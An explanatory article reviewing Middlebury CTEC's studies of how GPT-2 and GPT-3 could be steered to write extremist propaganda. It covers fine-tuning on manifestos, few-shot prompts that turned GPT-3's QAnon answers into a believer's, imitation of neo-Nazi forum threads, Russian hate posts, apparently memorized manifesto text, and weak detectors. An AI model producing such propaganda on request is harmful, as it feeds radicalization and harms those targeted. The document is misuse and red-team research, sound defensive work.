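# The Middlebury counterterrorism center's 2020 report on GPT-3 and radicalization

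## What did CTEC find when it tested GPT-2 for OpenAI in 2019?

*The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse, is a report on whether violent extremists could use GPT-3, a text-writing model made by the AI company OpenAI, to spread their ideas and win recruits. McGuffie and Newhouse both worked at the Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism (CTEC) at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in Monterey, California. In 2019, OpenAI gave CTEC early access to GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2, and CTEC published a study that serves as the 2020 report's baseline for judging GPT-3.

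CTEC was still new when it studied GPT-2. Jason Blazakis, its founding executive director, says in Middlebury's *$2 Million Gift Will Fund Expansion of the Center on Terrorism* that its first year was 2018. CTEC studies extremism of every ideology and offers analysis to technology companies and governments. *The Industrialization of Terrorist Propaganda*, its GPT-2 study, is dated October 2019. Blazakis wrote it with McGuffie and Newhouse, whom CTEC listed as its deputy director and its researcher on online extremism, respectively. Blazakis still heads CTEC in 2026, but Middlebury will end its programs at the Institute by summer 2027 and has agreed to sell the campus to Soka University of America, according to the Middlebury Institute's *Middlebury Concluding Programs at the Institute by Summer 2027*.

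### Language models, fine-tuning and prompting

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. By adding one likely word after another, it can write whole paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2 on February 14. The company had trained it only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, yet it could also summarize, translate and answer questions to some degree. Developers measure a model's size in parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and larger models generally write better.

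A user can get a particular kind of text from a model by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of texts. Because this changes the model itself, a model fine-tuned on sermons, for example, tends to write sermons whatever the user's prompt. Fine-tuning takes a collection of suitable texts, some technical skill, hours of computing time and, for GPT-2, a copy of the model.

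Prompting does not change the model. In few-shot prompting, the user puts a few examples into the input and the model continues the pattern (one-shot prompting uses a single example, and zero-shot uses none). McGuffie and Newhouse regard this ability as the main advance of GPT-3 and relied on it in 2020, whereas they had to fine-tune GPT-2.

OpenAI also released the two models differently. It eventually published GPT-2 for anyone to download, but it offered GPT-3 through an API, a service that lets users send text to a model on the company's computers and get text back. A company can monitor how people use an API and cut off their access, which it can't do with a model they have already downloaded.

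### The staged release and OpenAI's partners

In February 2019 OpenAI declined to publish the full GPT-2, citing the danger of malicious use, and instead released a version with 124 million parameters, about 8% of the full size. In May it released a version with 355 million and began calling its policy a "staged release", as MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) recounts. A version with 774 million parameters followed in August. The full model, with 1.5 billion, came out on November 5, and Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) reported it the same day. OpenAI meant to use the pauses to see what people did with each version and to study the risks of the next one.

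For part of that study the company turned to outsiders. In August OpenAI named four research partners with access to the 774-million version and to the unreleased full model:

- Cornell University, on how easily machine-written disinformation takes people in;
- CTEC, on how terrorists and extremists could misuse GPT-2 online;
- the University of Oregon, on bias in the model;
- the University of Texas at Austin, on whether statistical methods can still detect GPT-2's output after fine-tuning.

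OpenAI planned to release the full model within a few months, but said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change the plan.

OpenAI's model-sharing agreement, which the company published for other organizations to adapt, gave it a good deal of control. Partners had to send OpenAI an update every four weeks and any manuscript 30 days before submitting it. They could publish only with OpenAI's approval, which the company could withhold on safety grounds alone. They also could not use the model outside the agreed project or pass it on, Toby Shevlane notes in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford dissertation that draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers.

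The GPT-2 study is therefore outside research but not fully independent, because OpenAI, whose model CTEC was testing, could have stopped the paper. This calls for some caution, although it is hard to say which findings OpenAI would have preferred. Evidence of danger justified its decision to hold the model back in February but made the release planned for the autumn more awkward.

While the work was under way, a member of the CTEC team, posting on the forum Hacker News as newhaus1994, wrote that the aim was to measure whether text generators would help extremist groups scale up their propaganda, or whether that risk was nonsense. The commenter said the team generally supported open-sourcing technology and hoped to help people prepare for a model that was already out. The commenter also predicted that the public would feel the automation of propaganda and radicalization "in the coming months".

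Shevlane finds that the partner program was too small for what OpenAI relied on it to do. OpenAI's staff had to approve each project, and most AI researchers got the larger versions only when everybody else did. One interviewee recalled a colleague on OpenAI's policy team warning in April 2019 that the company had nowhere near enough research to make good decisions. The limits on access also led some of the people who could not get the model to build their own. Graduate students at Brown University, who had wanted to study GPT-2, replicated it and published the result. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done the same, so whatever CTEC found, OpenAI could decide only when to publish its own copy.

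### How CTEC tested the model

Newhouse, Blazakis and McGuffie tested whether GPT-2 could produce text consistent with a given ideology. They collected four sets of extremist writing (white supremacist, Marxist-Leninist, anarchist and jihadist) and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on each. Small groups without state backing could have done this fine-tuning. McGuffie and Newhouse later wrote that it took 10 to 12 hours on a modestly powered virtual machine rented from Microsoft's Azure service, which they used to imitate the resources of such groups.

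They then had each of the four models write about 50 pieces of text. All four started from the same neutral phrase, and the researchers chained the outputs so that each piece led into the next. Because the opening phrase had no political content, any drift into jihadist themes must have come from the fine-tuning.

Measuring the result was harder. No accepted scale can score a paragraph as, say, 80% anarchist, so the researchers used two indirect measures of ideology. They counted keywords to find the terms that distinguished each model's output from that of the other three. They also ran topic clustering, in which a program groups texts by the words they share, without data on which model produced each one. If the groups match the four models, each model's texts have a distinct subject matter.

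They mostly lined up. The keywords fitted the ideologies, and the researchers concluded that GPT-2 picks up the nuances of an ideology fairly quickly and can then write text that is consistent in substance. The exception was the right-wing texts, for which one of the clustering methods gave a mixed result, and which did not fall neatly into their own group. Word-based clustering cannot show why. The white supremacist model may have drifted off topic, or it may have stayed on topic but used words that the other three movements also use.

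These measurements support a narrower conclusion than the study's title suggests. Keyword counts and clusters show that a model writes about the right topics in the right vocabulary. A text can pass both tests and still be rambling, self-contradictory or dull, and neither test measures whether it would persuade a reader. The 50 texts per model were also less varied than that number suggests, because every chain started from one phrase and each text influenced the next, so an ideological turn in one text carried over into the text that followed.

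The researchers knew that word counts were only a beginning. They planned a close linguistic analysis of the outputs and a survey to see whether experts on extremism and non-experts could tell real extremist texts from fake ones. The survey would have addressed the larger gap, because the first round of work did not systematically test the outputs on human readers.

Fine-tuning also had practical drawbacks, which McGuffie and Newhouse described a year later. The white supremacist model, trained on the full-length manifestos of mass shooters, produced convincingly radical text for most prompts, but the text always sounded like a manifesto. A user who wanted jihadist material, short posts or forum chatter would have had to collect different texts and train the model again.

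### The test of the Grover detector

CTEC also ran a small test of whether existing software could catch this kind of text. It used Grover, a language model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI that can both write fake news and detect it. The team built Grover partly because access to GPT-2 was limited. Grover's lead author told Shevlane that OpenAI had offered only a demonstration version of a smaller GPT-2, with no way to change how the program picked its words.

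Grover failed to detect most of the output from CTEC's fine-tuned models, labeling it as human writing. This agreed with what OpenAI had reported in August, when it put the accuracy of current detectors in the low to mid 90s (in percent) and found that fine-tuning a language model lowered it further. Detectors learn the statistical patterns of the text they are trained on, and fine-tuning changes the patterns in a model's output.

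However, nearly all of Grover's mistakes were machine-written texts that it labeled as human. It almost never labeled a human text as machine-written, so CTEC saw a use for its "machine" labels even though its "human" labels were unreliable. A few "machine" labels on posts from one account could give an analyst reason to look closer.

A detector that misses most machine-written posts can still separate a machine's account from a human's quite well. Suppose a hypothetical detector catches only 10% of machine-written posts and wrongly flags 0.5% of human ones. An account with 50 machine-written posts would get three or more flags about 89% of the time, while an account with 50 human posts would do so about 0.2% of the time.

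The calculation assumes that the detector's mistakes fall at random, but they may not. A person who writes in a stiff or repetitive style, or who pastes the same slogans into every post, could set off the detector repeatedly. The calculation also depends heavily on the rate of false alarms, which a small test cannot measure precisely. If a detector makes no mistakes on 100 human texts, its true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 3%, and at that rate about one human account in five would collect three flags. CTEC's idea is sound as a way to choose accounts for a human analyst to examine, but it would need far more testing before it could justify automatic removal.

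### OpenAI releases the full model

On November 5, 2019, OpenAI published the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 together with five findings from the months since February, one of which came from CTEC's work. OpenAI wrote that extremist groups could misuse GPT-2 by fine-tuning it, and that CTEC had shown how to create models that generate "synthetic propaganda" for all four ideologies. It also repeated CTEC's point that detection software with low accuracy could still give experts reasonable suspicion. CTEC announced the study the same day and said it was "pumped up" about the work with OpenAI. Two days later, the British newspaper The Independent mentioned the extremist threat in the subheading of Andrew Griffin's story *AI deemed 'too dangerous to release' makes it out into the world* (2019).

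OpenAI based its case for releasing the full model on other evidence, mainly from Cornell. Researchers there had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text on a scale of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The score rose by 0.65 points between the first two versions but only 0.19 between the last two. Since the 774-million version was already public, OpenAI reasoned that the full model would add little, and said the scores made it "more inclined" to release it.

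The reasoning holds for how believable people found the text, which is what Cornell measured, but it does not apply directly to CTEC's question. A propagandist who fine-tunes a model cares how well it absorbs an ideology and how long it stays on topic, and the Cornell scores do not show how much a larger model helps with either.

OpenAI also reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money), but no working code, instructions or actual cases. The company conceded that it could not be aware of every threat, and it thought misuse would become more likely as text generators grew more reliable and coherent. The lack of known cases over nine months was mildly reassuring at best, because the public had only the smaller versions for most of that time and because fine-tuned text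 that passes for human writing would be hard to notice.

By then OpenAI had its own detector, which caught about 95% of the full model's output. OpenAI considered this too low for a detector working alone. If such a detector also misclassified 5% of human-written posts, a platform that checked a million of them would wrongly flag 50,000. OpenAI wanted to combine detection with human judgment and with metadata about who posted a text, when and from where. It said it was publishing the full model to help with detecting GPT-2's output, and acknowledged that releasing the detector as well would help some adversaries evade it.

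Other developers had released larger language models since August, and OpenAI accepted that a determined group could replicate such a model without its help. OpenAI kept to its schedule to give the field a complete example of a staged release. After the release, anyone could download the full GPT-2 and fine-tune it as CTEC had done.

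## What did the 2020 report ask GPT-3 to do, and what did it produce?

McGuffie and Newhouse tested GPT-3 in the summer of 2020, soon after OpenAI launched its API. They had access through the company's API Academic Access Program, which admitted very few researchers at first. In September, OpenAI said that tens of thousands of people had applied and that it was prioritizing work on fairness and representation. It also named the Middlebury Institute as one of three academic partners that already had results.

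CTEC released the report on September 9, according to Anna Phillips in the center's weekly news digest. The paper went up on arXiv, an online archive of research papers, on September 15. On the day of release, Newhouse wrote on Twitter that he and his co-author had spent "the last few months" on the experiments and had "intentionally built a Q bot" (reproduced in Gizmodo Australia, 2020).

The researchers wanted to know whether GPT-3 could write far-right extremist text that was consistent, accurate and credible, and how useful such text would be for radicalizing people. Every sample they printed came from their first or second attempt at a prompt. Running a prompt many times and printing only the best result could have made the model look more dangerous than it was.

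### Factual questions

McGuffie and Newhouse began by asking GPT-3 plain questions about the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force; QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret cabal in American government; and the Atomwaffen Division, an American neo-Nazi group. They concluded that GPT-3 had deep knowledge of extremist communities and answered with a "high degree of accuracy". If a model already has a movement's names, history and vocabulary, a propagandist does not need to supply them.

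The answers are broadly correct but contain several errors. GPT-3 gave 1971 as the birth year of Wagner's founder, Dmitry Utkin. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2021/2197* (2021), which imposed sanctions on Utkin, gives June 1970. GPT-3 also never named Yevgeny Prigozhin, who financed the group according to the same decision. This omission is more serious than the wrong year because an account of a mercenary company should include who paid for it. Wagner belongs in a study of the far right partly because of Utkin, who reportedly chose the call sign "Wagner" out of sympathy for Nazi ideology, according to Meduza's *The other founder* (2023).

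GPT-3 placed Atomwaffen co-founder Brandon Russell at Florida State University. He actually attended the University of South Florida, according to WUSF's *Leader of Tampa neo-Nazi group convicted of plotting Maryland power grid attack* (2025). GPT-3 also correctly linked the neo-Nazi writer James Mason to the American Nazi Party, though Mason never led it. *James Mason*, a profile by the Southern Poverty Law Center, an American civil rights organization that tracks hate groups, reports that he joined the party's youth group at 14, when George Lincoln Rockwell was leader. Matt Koehl took over after Rockwell's assassination, according to the same profile.

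GPT-3 also wrongly named Adolf Hitler as the author whom Atomwaffen's members idolize. Hitler is a safe guess for any neo-Nazi group, but the answer misses what set Atomwaffen apart. The group made its members read Mason's *Siege*, a collection of 1980s newsletters that advocates terrorism. *Neo-Nazi Terrorism and Countercultural Fascism* calls it the "bible" of the new wave of aspiring neo-Nazi terrorists to which Atomwaffen belonged. A supposed member who did not mention Mason could look like an outsider to the others.

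GPT-3 could not look anything up. It produced likely words, and a neighboring year or a better-known university is often nearly as likely as the correct one. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that it answered 64.3% of questions in the TriviaQA trivia set correctly from memory with no examples in the prompt, and 71.2% with many. The handful of answers about extremists are too few to give a comparable percentage, but "high degree of accuracy" fits their general picture better than their details. That may be enough for propaganda, because its readers seldom check details such as a birth year.

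### The QAnon example

McGuffie and Newhouse then tested whether they could change the point of view in GPT-3's answers. QAnon's followers believe that "Q", an anonymous poster, is a government insider revealing Donald Trump's secret war against a cabal of child abusers. When McGuffie and Newhouse asked about QAnon without giving GPT-3 any slanted material, it gave neutral answers that described what the posts claimed without endorsing them.

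The researchers next asked the unchanged model the same questions, but first gave it three question-and-answer pairs with answers that a believer might have written. GPT-3 now answered like a believer, treating Q as a genuine insider and presenting the conspiracy as fact.

The slanted pairs changed GPT-3's answers because the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) based on all the tokens before it. This probability is P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁; θ), where wₜ is the next token and θ is the model's 175 billion parameters. The pairs changed the preceding text, w₁ to wₜ₋₁, but not the parameters. GPT-3 had been trained on both neutral descriptions of QAnon and believers' own posts, so it could continue either kind of text. The three pairs made the prompt look as if a believer had written it, so a believer's answer became the most likely continuation.

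A simplified calculation with invented numbers illustrates why three pairs can be enough. Suppose that believers write only 1% of the texts in which such questions appear, and that a believer is ten times as likely as anyone else to give each slanted answer. The odds that a believer wrote the text start at 1 to 99 and rise to 10 to 99 after one pair, 100 to 99 after two and 1,000 to 99 after three, a probability of about 91%. GPT-3 does not carry out this calculation explicitly.

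If a user deletes the examples from the prompt, GPT-3 gives neutral answers again. The researchers did not train the model on QAnon content, although Gizmodo Australia wrote that they had "trained" the bot on it. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns something new from the examples in a prompt or recognizes a pattern from its training, but recognition would be enough to produce the QAnon answers.

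GPT-3 could also take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, roughly 1,500 English words, which usually left room for 10 to 100 examples in OpenAI's tests. McGuffie and Newhouse needed only three examples, so a propagandist could switch ideologies by pasting in a different short text. With GPT-2, switching had required more fine-tuning.

### Forum threads, Russian posts and manifestos

Recruitment often happens in conversation, so the researchers also had GPT-3 imitate discussion threads from Iron March, a defunct neo-Nazi forum. Several violent groups had roots there. Atomwaffen formed on the forum, and the Southern Poverty Law Center's *Atomwaffen and the SIEGE parallax* (2018) calls it the incubator of American Vanguard. That group later gave rise to Vanguard America, which marched in Charlottesville in 2017.

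Given posts from the forum, GPT-3 continued the discussion in the same style. This is harder than answering questions because a convincing thread needs several voices that respond to one another and disagree a little while sharing an ideology. Generating threads is also closer to the use that worried CTEC most, because one person with such a model could make an empty forum look busy.

For the Russian test, McGuffie and Newhouse gave GPT-3 two real anti-Semitic posts in Russian, each with a short English description, and then asked in English for more posts on subjects such as immigration, Crimea and who runs the world. GPT-3 produced nationalist, xenophobic and conspiratorial comments in Russian. The researchers found more grammatical problems in these than in its English output but judged them understandable and ideologically consistent.

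An English speaker could thus use GPT-3 to produce propaganda in a language they cannot write, but they could not check the result, and native readers might notice the mistakes. The prompt also supplied much of the ideology, since it opened with two hateful posts and some of the requests invited a conspiratorial answer.

The last experiment returned to manifestos, which CTEC had tested with GPT-2. The researchers began the prompt with the opening of the manifesto by the man who attacked a Walmart in El Paso, Texas, in 2019, and GPT-3 produced a series of polemics in different styles. One imitated the Christchurch mosque attacker and was long and detailed enough that GPT-3 may have been repeating memorized text. Two others were written from the viewpoints of a sovereign citizen, who denies that any government has authority over him, and an anarcho-primitivist, who wants to abolish modern technology.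 They were shorter and more generic, but each followed its own ideology despite the white supremacist text in the prompt.

McGuffie and Newhouse write that radicalization generally happens through social interaction, real or apparent. They still consider manifestos important because communities organize around them, and because a single document is easy to share, can justify violence or give instructions for it, and may inspire imitators.

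### How CTEC judged the risk of radicalization

To connect these outputs with radicalization, the researchers adopted a definition from the Danish Security and Intelligence Service, which describes radicalization as an individual psychological process in a person seeking meaning. The person questions the existing order, moves toward a more extreme and often black-and-white worldview, and forms a new identity around it. The person also comes to feel personally responsible for changing the order and willing to use violence to do so.

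McGuffie and Newhouse then drew four features of online radicalization from earlier research and asked whether GPT-3's text could supply them:

- Group identity: the content offers several viewpoints within one narrow ideology, which attracts newcomers and isolates believers from other opinions. The researchers took this from Robyn Torok's 2013 model of online radicalization.
- Apparent engagement in a large movement: many active voices make a group look strong even if it is small. Here they cited Torok, a 2014 article on individual radicalization and the internet, and Marc Sageman's book *Leaderless Jihad* (2008), which describes the "in-group love" that online communities can foster.
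- Anonymity: people take part more often and more freely when nobody knows who they are. It also makes machine-written posts harder to recognize. The 2014 article and Torok's model support this feature as well.
- Regular transmission of narratives: repeated, consistent messages influence what people think, feel and do. The main source is a 2020 study of Canadian cases by Mehmet Bastug, Aziz Douai and Davut Akca. Sageman adds that feelings, especially about perceived moral wrongs, are more closely tied to changes in behavior.

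Some of the features fit the experiments better than others. The Iron March threads are directly relevant to group identity and apparent engagement, and the QAnon answers show that GPT-3 could repeat a narrative consistently. Anonymity comes from the forum, and a model can only take advantage of it. The researchers used the features to guide their reading of the outputs and did not score them.

The literature gives limited support. McGuffie and Newhouse acknowledge that much of it consists of case studies and that nobody has established precisely how much the internet contributes to terrorism, although researchers widely agree that it helps extremists radicalize and coordinate. The studies also dealt with communities of people, while the report assumes that synthetic posts can have the same effect in an anonymous community. This is plausible if readers believe people wrote them.

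### Findings and recommendations

McGuffie and Newhouse concluded that GPT-3 was significantly better than GPT-2 at generating extremist text and could accurately imitate the interactive, informational and influential content that draws people into violent far-right extremism. They described a scenario in which extremists lightly edit its output and use automation to spread it across forums. In a forum filled mostly with such text, dissent would be rare and the most extreme posts would get the most attention, so violent views could come to seem normal.

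The Middlebury researchers called OpenAI's preventive measures strong, though these mainly controlled who could use GPT-3 and for what. OpenAI limited access to approved customers, reviewed applications before they went live and listed radicalization among the grounds for cutting a user off. It was also wary of applications that let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt. Filters on the output were less advanced. The company was still experimenting with "toxicity filters", according to VentureBeat's *Cutting-edge language models can produce convincing misinformation if we don't stop them*. The report's samples show what GPT-3 would write for an approved user, so much of the protection depended on how OpenAI chose and monitored its users.

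For this reason the researchers were most concerned about a copycat model, their term for a model of similar ability that others might build and run without safeguards. They judged that extremists would likely succeed in using such a model with little experimentation. They thought extremists' own distrust of outsiders might limit its use. As people learn about synthetic text, they may rely more on sources they can verify, much as fake videos have made viewers warier. But distrust could also help a propagandist. McGuffie and Newhouse cite the historian Timothy Snyder's argument that the Russian state outlet RT gained from the idea that all media lie. If readers trust nobody, a source that floods them with text may still win some over.

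McGuffie and Newhouse first recommended that the companies that create and distribute language models impose strong and consistent restrictions. They also wanted those companies to invest in detection and filtering tools that ordinary people could use, develop these tools alongside the models, and supply them with any public text generator. Platforms and civil society groups would use detectors to find and expose harmful synthetic text.

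The researchers also proposed that governments and civil society groups run public campaigns on digital literacy and synthetic text, with support from AI researchers and companies. They wanted online communities to learn to value identified and verified sources, and social media platforms to tell users about the risks. They also called for formal partnerships between AI organizations and civil society to carry out advocacy like the campaigns over facial recognition, so that the debate would reach beyond specialists.

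CTEC worried most about copycat models, whose makers would not be bound by OpenAI's restrictions. The measures aimed at readers and platforms would therefore matter most in that case. These measures would be hardest to apply on anonymous extremist forums, whose members have little reason to ask for verified identities or install a detector. Mainstream platforms had more means and more reason to act, and could at least limit how far the material spread.

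McGuffie and Newhouse asked for two further studies. One would test whether people with little training, money or organizational support could fill a forum with synthetic extremist content that they had barely edited. The other would survey how believable and effective such content is on different kinds of platform.

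## How did the GPT-3 report change CTEC's earlier conclusions, and how strong is its evidence?

In 2020, McGuffie and Newhouse still held the GPT-2 study's main conclusion, that extremists could use a language model to expand their propaganda, but they changed their view of who could do it and what might stop them.

### What changed between the two studies

| | GPT-2 study (2019) | GPT-3 report (2020) |
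|---|---|---|
| Way of steering the model | Fine-tuning on a collection of texts, 10 to 12 hours | A few examples in the prompt |
| Ideologies | White supremacist, Marxist-Leninist, anarchist, jihadist | Mostly far right |
| Kinds of text | Manifesto-like polemics | Answers, forum threads, Russian posts, manifestos |
| Measure of quality | Keyword counts and topic clustering | The researchers' own reading |
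| Detector test | Grover, on a small sample | None |
| Main obstacle for a propagandist | Technical skill and suitable texts | Access to a hosted model |

McGuffie and Newhouse write that users could steer GPT-3 faster than GPT-2 "by several magnitudes". CTEC's timings support this. Fine-tuning GPT-2 took 10 to 12 hours, while GPT-3 gave slanted answers about QAnon within a few seconds, which is roughly 10,000 times faster. But GPT-2 needs to be fine-tuned only once and can then write any number of similar texts. Few-shot prompting therefore saves a propagandist much more work when they want many kinds of text than when they want thousands of similar posts.

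GPT-3's wider range of output brought CTEC's tests closer to a danger it had described a year earlier. Its GPT-2 study, published as an appendix to OpenAI's *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), described extremists trying to overwhelm conversations on YouTube, Reddit and 4chan. The CTEC researchers expected a slanted model to help introduce recruits to an ideology and to signal to existing members by placing extreme text in ordinary discussions. However, they had trained GPT-2 on manifestos, speeches and political books, so they could not test conversation until GPT-3.

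GPT-3 also seemed better at keeping to one side of an argument. One text from the white supremacist GPT-2 model attacked Christianity for several lines before it returned to attacking Islam. The researchers thought this happened partly because of a manifesto that sets out objections to Christianity in order to refute them. GPT-3's slanted QAnon answers did not switch sides this way, but one of them contradicted a claim in its neutral answers. When GPT-3 answered neutrally, it reported a QAnon claim that John F. Kennedy Jr. had faked his death. After the slanted examples, it answered that the "Deep State" had murdered him.

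Running GPT-3 took the computing resources of a large company, so most users would depend on a model that someone else hosted. The main obstacle for propagandists shifted from their own skill to the host's safeguards, and this change had the largest consequences for policy.

CTEC's hopes for detection changed little. In 2019 the researchers called real-time detection of fake extremist text "unrealistic" for the time being, but they valued the few correct warnings that Grover gave. In 2020 McGuffie and Newhouse again recommended detectors, without testing one on GPT-3's output. There was some reason to doubt that detectors would work well on it, since Solaiman and colleagues had reported in 2019 that a simple detector's accuracy fell from 88% on the smallest GPT-2 model to 74% on the largest, which had less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters.

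### OpenAI's ranking of possible misusers

In OpenAI's 2019 report, Solaiman and colleagues also ranked those who might misuse a language model by skill and resources. The lowest tier was people with little of either, who might act out of ideology or curiosity. The middle tier was people with moderate programming skills, who could build tools such as spam bots. The highest tier was "advanced persistent threats", well-funded and highly skilled groups with long-term aims, such as state-sponsored groups.

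To judge the lower two tiers, OpenAI monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organizing hate movements. After OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February, some users discussed misusing it, but they understood little about machine learning, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. OpenAI concluded that the threat from these tiers was less immediate than it had thought. It acknowledged that it could not observe states and sophisticated criminals nearly as well.

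OpenAI also warned that people had an incentive to build a public API for producing convincing messages, because getting a model to write them consistently without much human supervision was still difficult. It compared such a service to the DeepFakes app for face-swapped videos and to LOIC, a simple program for flooding a website with traffic, because both let unskilled people do harm. OpenAI called this "a substantial threat" but could not predict when it would arrive.

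In 2020 OpenAI itself opened an API, with reviews of applications and limits on use. The GPT-3 report supports the warning's point about skill. If a few pasted examples are enough to produce extremist text, not knowing machine learning no longer does much to stop a forum user from producing it.

The report says much less about whether such people would misuse the API. OpenAI had based its judgment on their lack of plans as well as their lack of skill, and McGuffie and Newhouse did not look for plans. They also did not test OpenAI's controls. They got access through an academic program, so they could not learn how easily an extremist might get an account or how soon OpenAI would notice one.

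### What the samples can support

The GPT-3 report contains seven numbered samples and a short extension of one of them. McGuffie and Newhouse printed only first or second attempts, but they could still choose which prompts to include. They do not state how many prompts they tried or how often GPT-3 failed.

The samples leave GPT-3's success rate very uncertain, even under generous assumptions. Suppose the researchers printed every prompt they tried and each one gave usable text within two attempts. If p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, the chance that all seven prompts succeed within two attempts is (1 − (1 − p)²)⁷. This is still about 5% when p is 0.41, so the samples cannot confidently rule out a failure rate of almost 60% per attempt. That rate might be acceptable to a propagandist who edits every post, but someone filling a forum automatically would post a lot of unusable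 text.

McGuffie and Newhouse did not give GPT-2 and GPT-3 the same prompts, or apply the keyword counts and clustering used in 2019 to GPT-3's output, so the comparison has no common measure. Their finding of "significant improvement" is well supported for ease of use and range, but for writing quality it depends on their own judgment. That judgment carries some weight because they were specialists in extremism, but they knew which text came from the model.

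The report also covers fewer ideologies. It has no jihadist or Marxist-Leninist samples, and only the short anarcho-primitivist text comes from outside the far right and related movements. GPT-3 was trained on web text, mostly in English, and may have had much better information about some movements than others. McGuffie and Newhouse limited their main finding to far-right radicalization, and the samples don't support a broader one.

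The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of data from readers. In 2019, CTEC planned a survey in which readers would score the texts for coherence, fluency and style, and describe the arguments in them. The GPT-3 report contains no results from that survey or from the planned linguistic analysis, though it again recommends a reader survey.

Writing for OpenAI, Solaiman and colleagues had meanwhile credited CTEC with confirming that fine-tuning tends to increase the "perceived humanness" of GPT-2's text. The study in their appendix does not support this claim about readers, because it reports only how the Grover software labeled the texts.

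McGuffie and Newhouse made a stronger claim in a section titled "Output Reveals Radicalization Efficacy". By their definition, radicalization ends in a willingness to use violence, but they did not measure anyone's beliefs or willingness to use violence. The output could therefore show only that GPT-3 imitates the kind of text found in radical communities.

### Was the manifesto text new?

The longest manifesto sample is the weakest evidence of what GPT-3 could compose. McGuffie and Newhouse describe the prompt as the first paragraph of the El Paso attacker's manifesto, which would mean that GPT-3 wrote the passage in the style of the Christchurch attacker. But that passage correctly gives the Christchurch attacker's age, country of birth and parents' ancestry, and names the cryptocurrency scheme from which he claimed to have made money. A model that was only imitating his style would have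 gotten most of these details wrong.

If GPT-3 produced the passage, it probably reproduced it from its training data. The manifesto appeared in March 2019, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on web pages collected between 2016 and 2019. The researchers may instead have included the passage in the prompt, since they titled the sample "Few-Shot Prompt With Mass Shooter Manifestos", in the plural. Either way, the passage does not show that GPT-3 could write a new manifesto of that length and detail. A search for long runs of words shared with the original would have exposed any copying, but McGuffie and Newhouse do not report one.

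Reproducing memorized terrorist manifestos is a problem for a company that wants to keep them off its service, but it is little help to a propagandist, because copying and pasting the original is easier. The shorter sovereign citizen and anarcho-primitivist texts are better evidence that GPT-3 can compose new text.

The GPT-2 study faced a similar risk. Its researchers limited each model's training to 500 epochs, or passes through the texts, to prevent overfitting, in which a model learns its training texts too exactly. Even so, one white supremacist output introduces its supposed author in words close to those of the Christchurch manifesto, which was in the training set.

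### How independent was CTEC?

A guide from CREST, a British center for research on security threats, describes the GPT-3 report as an assessment that OpenAI "commissioned". McGuffie and Newhouse credit only the API Academic Access Program. A commission would normally mean that OpenAI requested the work and probably paid for it, but nothing in the report indicates either. The guide also calls the report a "first exploration" of the subject and treats the potential of fine-tuning as "unevaluated", although CTEC had studied that potential in 2019.

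CTEC still depended on OpenAI for access, and the report does not state the terms. In 2019 OpenAI could block publication on safety grounds, but that agreement covered GPT-2. McGuffie and Newhouse called OpenAI's preventive measures "strong", their most favorable conclusion about the company, without testing them. Their emphasis on copycat models also suited OpenAI, which had just begun to offer GPT-3 through a controlled service. But they published samples that were embarrassing for OpenAI, and their concern about copies without safeguards makes sense whoever paid for the research.

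### Later tests of credibility

In 2021, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Truth, Lies and Automation*, a broader study of GPT-3. OpenAI gave the researchers free access to the model, and they tested it on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. GPT-3 did best at writing many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial, with little human help. It could also write longer stories to fit a worldview, but did so consistently only after fine-tuning.

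The CSET researchers confirmed that GPT-3 could easily imitate QAnon's style, but they could not say how QAnon's followers would respond, a question CTEC had also left open. They did test persuasion on ordinary political questions in a survey of 1,171 Americans, according to IFLScience's *AI Writes False News Remarkably Well With Little Human Input*. After people read five short messages written by GPT-3 and selected by humans, the share opposed to sanctions on China doubled. This is evidence that GPT-3's text could change opinions, although a view on sanctions is probably much easier to change than a commitment to violence.

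CSET also disagreed with CTEC about the remedy. Its researchers advised against trying to determine who or what had written a text, because GPT-3's writing blends in so well with human writing. They recommended targeting the infrastructure that spreads the text, such as fake social media accounts.

Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centered AI, described a later experiment that compared GPT-3's writing directly with real propaganda. The experiment was preregistered, meaning that the researchers fixed their plan before they collected data. American participants read either one of six articles from covert foreign propaganda campaigns or GPT-3's articles on the same topics. GPT-3's articles were nearly as persuasive, even before people improved the prompts and selected the best output. The experiment tested the same model as CTEC and measured persuasion, which CTEC had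 not, but it used state propaganda rather than extremist material.

The closest match to CTEC's planned reader survey is *Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible?* by Baele, Naserian and Katz (2024). They fine-tuned a model to write paragraphs in the style of Islamic State (ISIS) magazines and posts in the style of incel forums, where men blame women for their own lack of sexual relationships. Their readers were academics who had published peer-reviewed analyses of this kind of language.

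In one task, the experts had to separate ISIS or incel texts from other material, without knowing that some of the texts were machine-written. According to a CREST guide that draws on a 2022 version of the study, they attributed the fake ISIS paragraphs to ISIS in 87% of evaluations, one percentage point more often than the real ones. In the other task, the experts knew that some texts were synthetic, but they still did only slightly better than chance and had little confidence in their answers.

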